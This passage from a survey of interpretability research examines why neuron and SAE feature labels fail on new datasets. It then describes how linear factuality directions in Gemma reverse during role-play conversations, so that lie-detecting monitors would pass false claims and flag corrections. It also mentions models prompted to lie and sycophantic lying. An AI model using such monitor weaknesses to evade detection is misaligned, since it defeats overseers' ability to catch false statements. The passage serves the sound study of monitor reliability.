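The researchers also counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, after merging annotations that meant the same thing. This figure is less reliable than those in the table because one set of sentences can show several patterns, and annotators differed a lot in how many they noticed. At the extremes, one annotator recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions and another recorded 23 for 40. Counting patterns across two samples of the same corpus would have shown how much of the 2.5 comes from changing the corpus.

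### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The first is that the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a linear classifier can tell most of them apart with high accuracy. The top sentences along the same direction therefore come from different regions in different corpora.

This explains why the patterns differ. The second cause, which explains why there are patterns at all, is that BERT gives similar activations to sentences with similar content, and the top ten sentences along a direction are often neighbours. To test this, the researchers compared the similarities among the top sentences with those between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours in the whole space. The overlap between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions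 without one.

The difference is statistically clear overall, though not in two of the four corpora taken separately. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come mainly from such neighbourhoods. An overlap of 0.026 is evidence that the neighbourhoods contribute, but it seems rather small to show that they are the main source. Bolukbasi and colleagues also ruled out a simpler explanation, that a few odd sentences top every list. In the Quora corpus, the most distant 1% of sentences supplied 48% of all top activations, yet the illusion persisted when they left out the most distant 10%.

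The third cause is the annotators, who sometimes find patterns that aren't there.

The researchers distinguish concepts by how reliably a direction leads to them. In a small example that illustrates the difference, each sentence is a point with two coordinates. Sentences from a web forum lie on a horizontal line at height 0, and sentences from an encyclopaedia lie on one at height 5. The neuron's activation is the sentence's horizontal position.

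| Horizontal position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic in the forum | cooking | jobs | films | songs |
| Topic in the encyclopaedia | songs | rivers | elections | battles |
| Forum sentences with quotation marks | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Encyclopaedia sentences with quotation marks | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Forum sentences with "was" | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Encyclopaedia sentences with "was" | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

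The word "was" is a global concept here because it becomes more frequent with every step to the right, from any starting point. Quotation marks are a dataset-level concept because the same step makes them more frequent in the forum but has no effect in the encyclopaedia. Songs are a local concept. They form clusters at (3, 0) and (0, 5), and no single direction leads to more songs from every starting point.

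An analyst who reads the top ten forum sentences would label this neuron "songs". Only about two of the ten would contain the word "was", which is too few to count as a pattern under the annotators' rule. However, the presence of "was" is the only property in the table that the neuron tracks in both corpora.

BERT has some global directions. For every neuron and each of 915 common tokens, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five equal groups by the neuron's activation and checked whether the token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. If the groups were in random order, this would happen 1.7% of the time (2 of 120 orderings). Within a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs showed this trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four corpora, and about 1.6% showed it in the same direction in all four.

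If the trends in the four corpora were independent, the last figure would be about 0.06%, so chance is a poor explanation. But only about 7% of the pairs that passed in the novels passed in all four corpora. The tokens that passed in all four for the most neurons were mostly words such as "can", "is" and "are", which few analysts would call concepts.

### Changing the images used for labelling

Several methods explain an image classifier by running it on a probe dataset, a collection of images with concept labels that usually differs from the training images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used two probe datasets to produce separate explanations of the same network, a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 types of scene. The datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, have about 19,700 and 10,100 images respectively, with labelled objects and parts.

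One of the methods predicts the network's output from the labels and reports the concepts with the largest weights. For a hockey arena, these were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For a corn field, "dog" and "tire" appeared only with Pascal. The researchers also used NetDissect to label 123 neurons with each dataset, and 60 of them received very different labels. Neuron 239 became "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Other labels hardly changed, such as one that went from "plant" to "potted plant".

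How often each concept appears could explain part of this. Dogs are in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Suppose a neuron is active on every image with a dog and on 5% of the others. In 10,000 images with Pascal's share of dogs, it is active on 1,200 images with dogs and 440 without, and its IoU for "dog" is 0.73. With ADE20k's share, it is active on 50 images with dogs and about 500 without, and its IoU is 0.09. The neuron behaves the same way in both cases, but in the second, another concept could easily score higher and become its label.

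Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether neurons like 239 respond to both concepts. They found that the other dataset's concept usually scored below the method's cut-off of 0.04. That makes it less likely that the neurons respond to both, but doesn't rule it out, since the score may be low only because the concept is rare in that dataset.

They also fitted concept vectors for 32 concepts on each dataset. Each vector worked fairly well on its own data, as measured by the AUC. With $s^+$ for the score of a random example of the concept, $s^-$ for that of a random non-example, and ties counting as half, it is

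$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(s^+>s^-)+\tfrac12\,P(s^+=s^-)$$

The vectors had an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the two vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity that averaged about 0.08 and was −0.02 for "rock".

As with vectors fitted on different backgrounds, two vectors separated by a wide angle can still classify images the same way. The vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.1, but they rank images almost identically if the images hardly vary in the second and third components. Computing each vector's AUC on the other dataset would test more directly whether the concept transfers.

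Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, while Bolukbasi and colleagues advise using several datasets. A probe dataset close to the training data gives labels that suit typical inputs, so an analyst who wants one label per neuron should probably start with one. But such a dataset leaves out unusual inputs, where a wrong label does the most harm, and only further datasets can reveal those errors.

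### Do SAE features escape the problem?

SAE features are supposed to be cleaner than the single neurons in these studies. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features of the language model Gemma-2-9B help classify texts in 113 datasets. For eight of the tasks, they also had test data that differed in distribution from the training data, such as translations into another language or texts with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

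A single SAE feature, automatically labeled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English test sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of those sentences, its AUC was 0.64.

The AUC has a simple reading for a feature that is inactive on most texts. If the feature is active on a share $p$ of the positive examples and on none of the negative ones, it wins all comparisons for the active share and ties the rest:

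$$\mathrm{AUC}=p+\frac{1-p}{2}=\frac{1+p}{2}$$

On this assumption, 0.99 means that the feature is active on 98% of the sentences with a living room, and 0.64 means 28%. To find the reason for the drop, Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages. The feature was most active on the English version and not active on the French one at all. (What keeps the AUC above 0.5 in French is unclear. Some translated prompts may still contain English words.)

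The feature responds to an English phrase, much like the word features that insertion tests reveal, so its behavior was not unexpected. A good label would have been "the English phrase 'living room'", but no test on English sentences could have distinguished this label from the broader one.

The researchers also considered whether their classifiers did poorly on shifted data because they relied on features that only happened to correlate with the answer in training. They had a language model rank a classifier's eight features by how relevant their labels were, then removed the least relevant ones. For the living room task, this raised the AUC on French by 0.024, much less than the drop of 0.35 for the single feature, so the main weakness there was the relevant feature itself.

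Misleading correlations do occur in other datasets. In one, a feature that is mostly active on full stops and other punctuation separates ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset tend to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so an analyst who looked only at the AUC might mislabel the feature "AI-written text".

A feature can also score poorly because the dataset's labels are wrong. A feature for ungrammatical text has an AUC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists marked as acceptable or not. Many of its apparent errors are sentences that are labeled acceptable but look ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from the label 25% of the time. The vote is not a gold standard (native speakers had disagreed with 13% of labels in an earlier check), but it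 is enough to show that a low score could reflect errors in the labels instead of the feature.

### One concept in five datasets

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether a question can be answered, a concept that looks different from one dataset to the next. In SQuAD and two other datasets, a question is answerable if the given passage contains the answer. In a fourth, the model gets the values of some variables and an expression such as $n\times t$, which it can't compute if $t$ has no value. In the fifth, the text asks for the age of a person who may or may not be famous, so the model needs knowledge from outside the text.

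The researchers used 2,000 balanced examples from SQuAD to search the 131,000 features of an SAE on Gemma 2 for those that best predict answerability, then applied them to the other datasets. The best features predicted answerability correctly in about 80% of cases on SQuAD. If none of the 131,000 features were related to answerability, the best would reach about 55% on 2,000 examples by chance, so these features track something about answerable questions in SQuAD.

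The features transferred unevenly to other datasets. At layer 31, several did well on the equations, and a few did well on the celebrities or on the dataset most similar to SQuAD, but they did badly on the yes/no questions of BoolQ. A linear probe, which fits weights to the whole activation instead of choosing one feature, reached about 90% on SQuAD, but its results also varied widely on the other datasets. It did badly on the celebrities, where some single features did better. Combining several features improved the results on SQuAD but not on the other datasets.

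Since the linear probe fails too, the dictionary cannot be the only problem. The network may have a general signal for answerability that examples from SQuAD are too narrow to pick out, or it may have only separate signals for a missing passage, a missing value and an unknown name. Heindrich and colleagues found good features at layer 20 for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. They interpret this as a failure of the search. It fits the second explanation equally well, because finding a good feature for each dataset doesn't show that any one feature works for all of them.

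The data can influence the features earlier, when the SAE is trained. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values, and counted how many features of one had a close match in the other. For Pythia-2.8B, 29% of features matched when the SAEs were trained on text generated by the model itself, and 13% when they were trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions unlike the model's own training data.

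Text from the model was no better than ordinary web text, and for most models it was slightly worse. For Llama-3.1-8B, only 9% to 11% of the features had a match with any of the three texts. If an analyst labels a feature from such an SAE, another run on the same data would probably not reproduce that feature in the same form.

### Why a perfect fit leaves the rest of the space open

A geometric argument shows why a label can fit all available data and still fail on new inputs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs $C$ and a feature as the set of inputs on which it is active. In an SAE that uses the ReLU, feature $i$ is active wherever

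$$\langle w_i, x\rangle + b_i > 0$$

Here $w_i$ is the feature's row of encoder weights and $b_i$ is its offset. This region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it extends without limit beyond the bounded range that any discovery set covers.

Suppose that all cats in the discovery set lie near (2, 0), all dogs lie near (−2, 0), and a feature is active when the first coordinate is positive. The label "cat" then fits the whole discovery set, because the feature is active on every cat and no dog. A lorry at (1, 30) would also activate the feature, but the discovery set contains no such example.

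Zhang and colleagues call a match on the data separation, and a match in the whole space approximation. The two errors are

$$e_{\text{sep}}=\mu(C\,\triangle\,N),\qquad e_{\text{app}}=\nu(C\,\triangle\,\tilde N)$$

where $N$ is the feature's active region within the data, $\tilde N$ is the same region in the whole space, and $\triangle$ picks out the points that belong to one set but not the other. The distribution $\mu$ covers only the data, while $\nu$ can also give weight to points outside it. In the example, $e_{\text{sep}}$ is 0. If $\nu$ gives a tenth of its weight to lorries, $e_{\text{app}}$ is 0.1.

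Requiring several features to be active at once helps, because their half-spaces can enclose a bounded region. For a smooth convex region in $r$ dimensions, Zhang and colleagues derive an error bound proportional to $m^{-2/(r-1)}$, where $m$ is the number of features. Halving this bound takes twice as many features in 3 dimensions and 256 times as many in 17. The bound assumes well-placed boundaries, but SAE training does not optimize for them because the loss has no term for inputs outside the training data.

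For ten ImageNet classes, researchers selected combinations of features that match each class, then tested artificial points outside the data. When these points made up a fifth of the total, only 2.2% of them fell inside the regions defined by the selected combinations. For star ratings of restaurant and shop reviews, the figure was 0.6%. However, the artificial points lie in random directions, so they are probably easier to exclude than a photograph of an unfamiliar animal. Giving them more weight in the selection also raised the error on real images, from 4.1% to 6.6% in ReLU sparse autoencoders.

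A harder test left one class, a fish called the tench, out of the SAE's training data. With tench included, the best combination of ReLU features reached an F1 score of 0.87. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of marked images that are tench, and recall, the share of tench images that are marked. With tench left out, the best combination reached 0.74, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61. Features from other classes can therefore combine to detect a class the SAE never trained on, but they missed 39% of the tench images.

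An analyst who looks only at the marked images would see almost nothing but tench and would not notice the gap. The selection also used images labelled as tench, which is the easiest of the ten classes to separate, so results for other new classes may well be worse.

The proportions of a test set can inflate a label's score. Zhang and colleagues searched SAEs for Gemma-2-2B for features that match the first letter of a word. The closest feature for "b" is also active on fragments such as "getBean" and "listBox". A language model's rule for this feature scored 0.93 on a held-out sample with fixed numbers of tokens from each group, but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole test vocabulary.

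A rule's F1 score can depend heavily on how common a feature's tokens are in the data. A rule that selects 95% of the feature's tokens and 5% of all others has an F1 of 0.95 when half of the tokens belong to the feature. When only 5% do, half of the tokens it selects are wrong, and its F1 falls to 0.66.

### Weak and strong activations

Two analysts with the same data can disagree about what a feature means if one looks at the examples that activate it most strongly and the other looks at a sample of all the examples that activate it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe such a feature in a convolutional version of the vision model DINOv3. They steered an image generator towards higher values of the feature. At low values, the images showed green surfaces with line markings, like a tennis court, and usually no clear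 ball. At high values, every image had a prominent tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more.

The feature has at least two plausible labels. "Tennis ball" fits the strongest examples but would be wrong for many weak ones. "Tennis" fits both groups but would lead a reader to expect high values for an empty court.

Zhou and colleagues present this single feature as an illustration, and generated images may differ from photographs that activate the feature equally. Their score also combines activations across the image, adding 0.3 times the highest to 0.7 times the average. On a grid of 100 positions, a small ball that gives 10 at one position and 0 elsewhere scores about 3.1, and a court that gives 3 everywhere scores 3. So a higher score doesn't always mean a stronger activation at any one position, and part of the shift from court to ball could reflect how much of the image is active.

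The usual ways of choosing examples tend to show only part of a feature's activation range. Taking the top few shows only the strongest activations. Taking everything above a threshold mostly shows activations just above it, because strong activations are rarer than weak ones. If activation strengths follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, 63% of the examples above any threshold lie within 1 of it. With a low threshold, the tennis feature would appear to detect courts.

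Zhou and colleagues propose weighting images by $e^{\beta s}$, where $s$ is the score and $\beta$ sets how strongly high scores count, so that no image drops out abruptly. A simpler method, which needs no image generator, is to sort examples into five groups by activation, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did to count tokens. Neither method covers steering at several times a feature's maximum, because no natural example activates the feature that strongly.

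### Checking a label

Together, these studies suggest a procedure for an analyst who has found a label and wants to use it on other data.

1. Write down which inputs should activate the feature and which should not, before looking at new data. "Mentions of living rooms" predicts activity on French text, and "the English phrase" does not.
2. Test the label on several datasets of different kinds. At least one should resemble the network's training data, and at least one should keep the concept and change its form, for instance through translation.
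3. Mix in sets of random examples and the top examples of random directions, and don't tell the raters which is which. If random directions yield equally convincing labels, a clear pattern is not evidence for the feature.
4. Count missed cases as well as false alarms, in the proportions in which they occur in real data. The tench features would pass a test of precision alone.
5. Sample examples from the whole range of activation, and state the range in which the label holds.
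6. Inspect the failures before rejecting the label. The cause may be an error in the dataset or a concept that it doesn't label.
7. Train a second SAE with another random start and check whether a similar feature appears.

A label that passes describes when the feature is active on the kinds of data tried. Passing doesn't show that the network uses the feature, since the steps above only observe activity. It also doesn't show that the network represents the concept nowhere else. The lorry in the geometric example would still go unnoticed if none of the datasets contained one.

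Passing tests on several corpora is also weaker evidence for a label when an analyst checks many features. A label that fails on half of all corpora has a one in sixteen chance of passing on four corpora chosen at random. Among 10,000 such labels, about 625 would pass on all four.

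## Directions that change their meaning during a conversation

Within a single conversation, the text before each statement grows with every message, and a direction that works at the start may fail later. This is harder for an analyst to see than a change of dataset. Directions for factuality are an important case because they could be used to detect lies. A monitor could interrupt a reply if the model's activations indicate that its own statement is false.

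### Fitting the direction and reading it later

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction for factuality in Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter version. They had a language model write yes/no questions about basic science and about the model itself, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. It then rewrote each question so that the opposite answer was correct. Without this balance, the fitted direction could have represented the word "yes" instead of factuality.

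Gemma received each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and the researchers recorded the activation $x(q,a)$ at the answer. This gives a reading even for answers that Gemma would never choose. A logistic regression then found weights $w$ and an offset $b$ for the score

$$\phi(q,a)=w\cdot x(q,a)+b$$

which is positive for answers that it classifies as factual. Nine-tenths of the questions went into the fit and the rest into the test.

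To read the direction later in a conversation, the researchers append a question and one of its answers to the text so far and compute the same score. They summarise a set of questions by the margin

$$m=\sum_i \big[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\big]$$

where $a_i^+$ is the factual answer and $a_i^-$ the other one. Anything that the conversation adds equally to both scores cancels out. If the two answers to a question score 3 and −3, its share of the margin is 6. If the conversation lowers both scores by 4, they become −1 and −7, and the share is still 6, although a monitor with its threshold at zero would now call both answers false. A negative margin means that the false answers score higher than the true ones on balance.

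In a warm-up experiment, Lampinen and colleagues fitted the direction on questions with no conversation before them. They then placed a short exchange before the test questions, in which the user declares opposite day and the model gives two absurd answers, such as that the Earth is larger than the sun. By the end of the exchange, the margin was negative. A direction for ethical answers also reversed, as did both directions in Qwen3 14B, a model from another family.

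With no conversation, the true answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so fitting a direction can't separate the two. The sheep vector had the same problem, because its fit couldn't separate wool from the absence of grass. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data and used the resulting direction in their main experiments.

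### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

One of the two main conversations, taken from earlier research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma wrote neither script, but the researchers replayed both as though it had.

In both conversations, the margin for questions about the topic became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

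| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakra result is clearer than the consciousness result, because scoring the consciousness questions requires assuming that Gemma has no experiences. The distinction between generic and relevant questions is also imprecise. The identity questions count as generic, yet Gemma's accuracy on them fell by more than 26 percentage points in the conversation where the model calls itself a god.

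The reversal appeared in the first layers where factuality was readable, about a third of the way through the model, and persisted in later layers. The researchers had chosen their main layer partly by how well it classified generic questions within these conversations, which could make those questions look more stable than they are. This is a minor concern because the results were similar across layers. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and barely present in the 4-billion one, possibly because the smallest model makes less use of a long conversation.

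Contrast-Consistent Search, which fits a direction without labels, did no better. It looks for a direction whose readings for "Yes" and "No" are consistent with each other. Of 100 runs, 70 found directions that classified at least 90% of the held-out generic questions correctly when no conversation came before them. After a long conversation, these directions often did worse than chance, even on generic questions.

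The reversal was similar when Gemma wrote its own replies to nearly the same user messages about consciousness. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings reversed whenever the speaker changed. Adding an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticises its earlier replies moved the margin back towards the correct answers, but not above zero. Science fiction had much less effect. A story that the model had supposedly written about a civilisation inside the sun changed the readings very little, and one about a language model becoming conscious changed them somewhat more.

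### What the reversal could mean

The direction may still represent factuality, in which case the model's representation of the claim has moved along it. The direction may instead have changed meaning during the conversation and now track something else, such as what the character the model is playing would assert. The fit may also never have isolated factuality, so that the direction mixed factuality with something else from the start.

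The following table, which describes the factual answer in four situations, shows why these readings are hard to separate.

| Question and context | True? | Called for by the prompt? | Believed by the character? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, no conversation | yes | yes | yes |
| Science, opposite day | yes | no | yes |
| Science, after the chakra conversation | yes | yes | yes |
| Chakras, after the chakra conversation | yes | no | no |

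The training data covered only the first two situations. They distinguish the truth from the answer the prompt calls for, but not from what the character believes, because someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers.

Suppose truth contributes a component of 1 or −1 to the activation and the character's belief contributes a component of 2 or −2. The shortest vector that scores one class of training examples at least 1 and the other at most −1 gives these components weights of 0.2 and 0.4. A factual answer then scores 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 in the first three situations and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 in the last. The score changes sign on exactly the questions where Gemma's direction reversed, even though the truth component is 1 in every situation.

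Results on the generic questions stayed stable, so the direction didn't just break down in long texts. But these questions can't be used to tell truth from the character's beliefs, since a believer in chakras can agree with everyone else about sound in a vacuum. The argument between the two copies makes it unlikely that the model lastingly changed what it holds true, and the stories suggest that the topic alone is not enough to explain the results. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation, but their controls leave open whether the direction changed its meaning or had always included the speaker's point of view.

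Research on historical characters complicates the role-play explanation. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play people such as Darwin, and compared false statements the person would have believed with false statements the person would have rejected. When only a prompt gave the model its role, it answered every question about its identity in character. But the readings for false statements the person would have believed stayed well below those for true statements. They were still higher than the readings for statements the person would have rejected, so the role had some effect.

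Playing a role does not seem to be enough to reverse a factuality direction, since Darwin's belief in a light-carrying ether did not come out as true when the model played Darwin. The model may also need to have argued for the claims earlier in the text, as it had in the chakra conversation. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the models and fitted directions also differ. Running the chakra script and the Darwin prompt on one model with one direction would help explain why the results differ.

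An earlier study, *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), tested three ways of fitting the direction on four models. Context that supported or contradicted a sentence changed its reading, as it should, because the truth of many sentences depends on what came before. But irrelevant context also had a sizeable effect.

### Does the network still represent the truth?

When a sheep vector failed on roads, an analyst could fit a new one on more varied backgrounds. To test whether Gemma still represents the facts about chakras, an analyst could similarly fit a new direction on training data that includes role-play conversations, then test it on conversations about other topics.

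In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate direction in Llama 3.3 70B for each of five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each direction worked well on the other four types. But the AUC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user, and it was just as low when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. Yet a single direction fitted to all the datasets worked well on all of them.

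The failure of a fitted direction therefore doesn't show that the network lacks a more general one. But the combined direction was fitted to examples of every kind of lie in the test, so it might still fail on an unfamiliar conversation.

Ying and colleagues also address the problem that two directions can be far apart and still classify alike. They weight the cosine similarity by $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary along each component and together:

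$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

The vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) from the comparison of probe datasets have an ordinary similarity of 0.1. If their three components are uncorrelated and have variances of 1, 0.01 and 0.01, the weighting raises the similarity to 1/1.09, or about 0.92. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a direction transferred, while the ordinary measure explained 56%.

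In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) fitted one direction under a prompt to be honest and another under a prompt to lie. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions were nearly parallel in early layers, began to diverge around layer 9 and were almost opposite in late layers. A classifier could separate true from false statements well under either prompt.

This separation doesn't prove that late layers still represent the truth. Yang and colleagues kept only the trials in which the model followed its instructions. When it lies, every true statement leads to the answer "false", so activations that contained only the planned answer would separate true from false statements just as well. The early layers are better evidence that the model retrieves the fact before inverting it. In Gemma's conversations, the readings were already reversed in the first layers where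 factuality was readable, so retrieval followed by inversion may not explain them.

### Steering at different points in a conversation

Steering at the answer token comes too late to change the answer, so Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token before it, to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes". With no conversation, steering Gemma along this direction made it more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about both chakras and consciousness. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made Gemma more likely to answer "No" to the chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, it still made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to the consciousness questions.

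Both question sets contain equal numbers of yes and no answers, so the reversal doesn't come from a surplus of either answer. The push may still signal that the statement in the question is true, with later layers converting this into the answer the character would give. Gemma got every chakra question wrong at that point, so "true" would lead to "No". The experiment doesn't test this explanation. It also uses a different direction from the main experiments, so it can't show whether the reversed readings in those experiments affect what Gemma says.

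An effect measured in short prompts can therefore reverse later in a conversation, and checking one long conversation might not reveal this. Ying and colleagues found another reason not to infer a direction's steering effect from how well it detects a concept. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made their model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse.

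### Words that take their places from the prompt

A prompt can also change how words relate to one another in activation space. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a square grid. They generated text by walking at random between neighbouring words, and Llama-3.1-8B had to continue the walk without a description of the grid. They averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens and plotted these averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough text, the plot at layer 26 resembled the grid.

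They measured the match by the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the averages $h_i$ and $h_j$ of linked words:

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

$A_{ij}$ is 1 if two words are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose three words form a line and each average is a single number. If the numbers are 0, 1 and 2 in order along the line, the squared distances across the two links add up to 2. If they are 0, 2 and 1, the sum is 5. The formula counts each link twice, which doubles both values. The energy also falls if all the averages move closer together, so later researchers divide it by the same sum over all pairs, which gives 2/6 and 5/6 here.

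The model's accuracy, the total probability it gives to valid next words, rose slowly at first and then much faster once the text reached a certain length. This length was greater for larger grids. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the rapid rise. Park and colleagues interpret this as the model learning the structure before it can use it.

The original meanings can remain alongside the new ones. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the two strongest directions still showed the ordinary order. The scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth directions, and with enough text the model's predictions followed it. An analyst who looked only at the two strongest directions would see the usual meaning and miss the one the model was using for the task.

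### Learned structure or copied neighbours

The grid may be a by-product of simple copying. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, reproduced the result with an accuracy of about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, replicated it independently. Arditi attributes the predictions to induction circuits, in which some attention heads pass on information about the previous word and others look up what followed the current word earlier. Copying that word gives a valid prediction because, in a random walk, any word that followed the current one is its neighbour.

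Switching off the four strongest lookup heads lowered the accuracy to about 0.60, and switching off the strongest 32 lowered it to about 0.40. Switching off 32 random heads left it near 0.85. The grid remained visible without the 32 lookup heads, but broke up without the 32 strongest previous-word heads.

A small example shows how mixing in the previous word can create such a structure. Suppose four words, A, B, C and D, are arranged in a ring, and their vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so the squared distance between any two is 2. Adding to each vector the average of its two neighbours' vectors reduces the squared distance between neighbours, such as A and B, to 1, but leaves the squared distance between opposite words, such as A and C, at 2. The calculation brings neighbours closer together without representing the ring as a whole. Arditi acknowledges that this account is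 incomplete, because the heads are active from the start but the grid appears only after many tokens.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that copying and learned structure work together. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring and found the two structures in separate sets of directions. They would expect copying to produce a single blend instead. Running the mixing calculation on both graphs would test that expectation. But their energy measure, for which lower is better, rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the text got longer.

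Their strongest evidence comes from steering. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations to a ring text moved the predictions 45% of the way towards the grid, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. So the model has usable information about which graph the text follows. Replacing a late activation in a ring text with one from a grid text also shifted predictions towards links that the ring text had never shown. But the grid text could have shown those links, so the replacement may only have carried over predictions copied from it.

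Even where the structure is present, the model may not be able to use it later. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) replicated the reorganisation in three Gemma 3 models and in OLMo-2. The models continued a walk well when it was part of their own reply, but did poorly when it was in the user's message and they had to answer afterwards, even though the structure in the activations was about equally good in both cases. In another task, examples showed a rule such as moving two steps down the grid. Accuracy on the 4 by 4 grid reached about 40%, while some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed the coordinates.

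### Monitors checked only on short prompts

A factuality monitor validated on isolated questions would have accepted false claims about chakras and flagged corrections. Regular test questions about general facts wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the monitor's readings on those questions stayed stable. A useful check has to test claims made in the conversation itself, at several points and with both answers to each question.

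A live monitor reads only the answer the model gives, so it can't compute a margin as the researchers did. It has to rely on a fixed threshold, which fails if the conversation shifts all the scores, even when the direction doesn't reverse. Lampinen and colleagues observed such a shift towards "non-factual" in the conversation about consciousness.

A monitor can handle long texts after training only on short ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a monitor trained on long texts had a test error of about 2.38%, and a better-designed one trained only on short texts had 2.53%. Training on long texts took 22 times the resources. However, a low average error is weak evidence that a monitor works in rare conversations where the readings reverse.

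It is not known how rare these changes are, because Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and chose dramatic ones. Until there are results from ordinary use, the label "factual" can be trusted only on the kinds of prompt where someone has tested it. Labels for SAE features could also be wrong on untested prompts, which is one reason to build dictionaries that model earlier tokens.

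## Representing a visual concept together with its surroundings

A single vector for a concept such as "sheep" or factuality can fail in contexts missing from its training data. Researchers working with images have instead fitted a separate vector for the concept in each photograph, so that the vector also describes the background, and then looked for patterns among these vectors.

### One image, one outline, one vector

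Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, call such a vector a local concept embedding, or LoCE. It requires one image and an outline of the concept, for instance a cat. As in Net2Vec, the vector $v$ has one weight for each channel, or filter, of the activation map. (For a vision transformer, they arrange the patch tokens in a grid again and leave out the class token.) The weighted sum of the channels is the projection

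$$P(v;x)=p\Big(\sum_k v_k\,A_k(x)\Big)$$

where $A_k(x)$ is the map of channel $k$ for image $x$, and $p$ rescales the result to 100 by 100 positions. The predicted mask then follows as in Net2Vec, with a function $\sigma$ that turns scores into numbers between 0 and 1 and a cut-off of 0.5. But Net2Vec fits its vector to many images at once, while LoCE takes its negative examples only from the background of this one cat.

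The fit maximises a balanced agreement between the prediction and the outline:

$$J(v)=\frac{1}{hw}\sum_u\Big[\alpha\,\sigma(P_u)\,G_u+(1-\alpha)\big(1-\sigma(P_u)\big)(1-G_u)\Big],\qquad \alpha=1-\frac{|G|}{hw}$$

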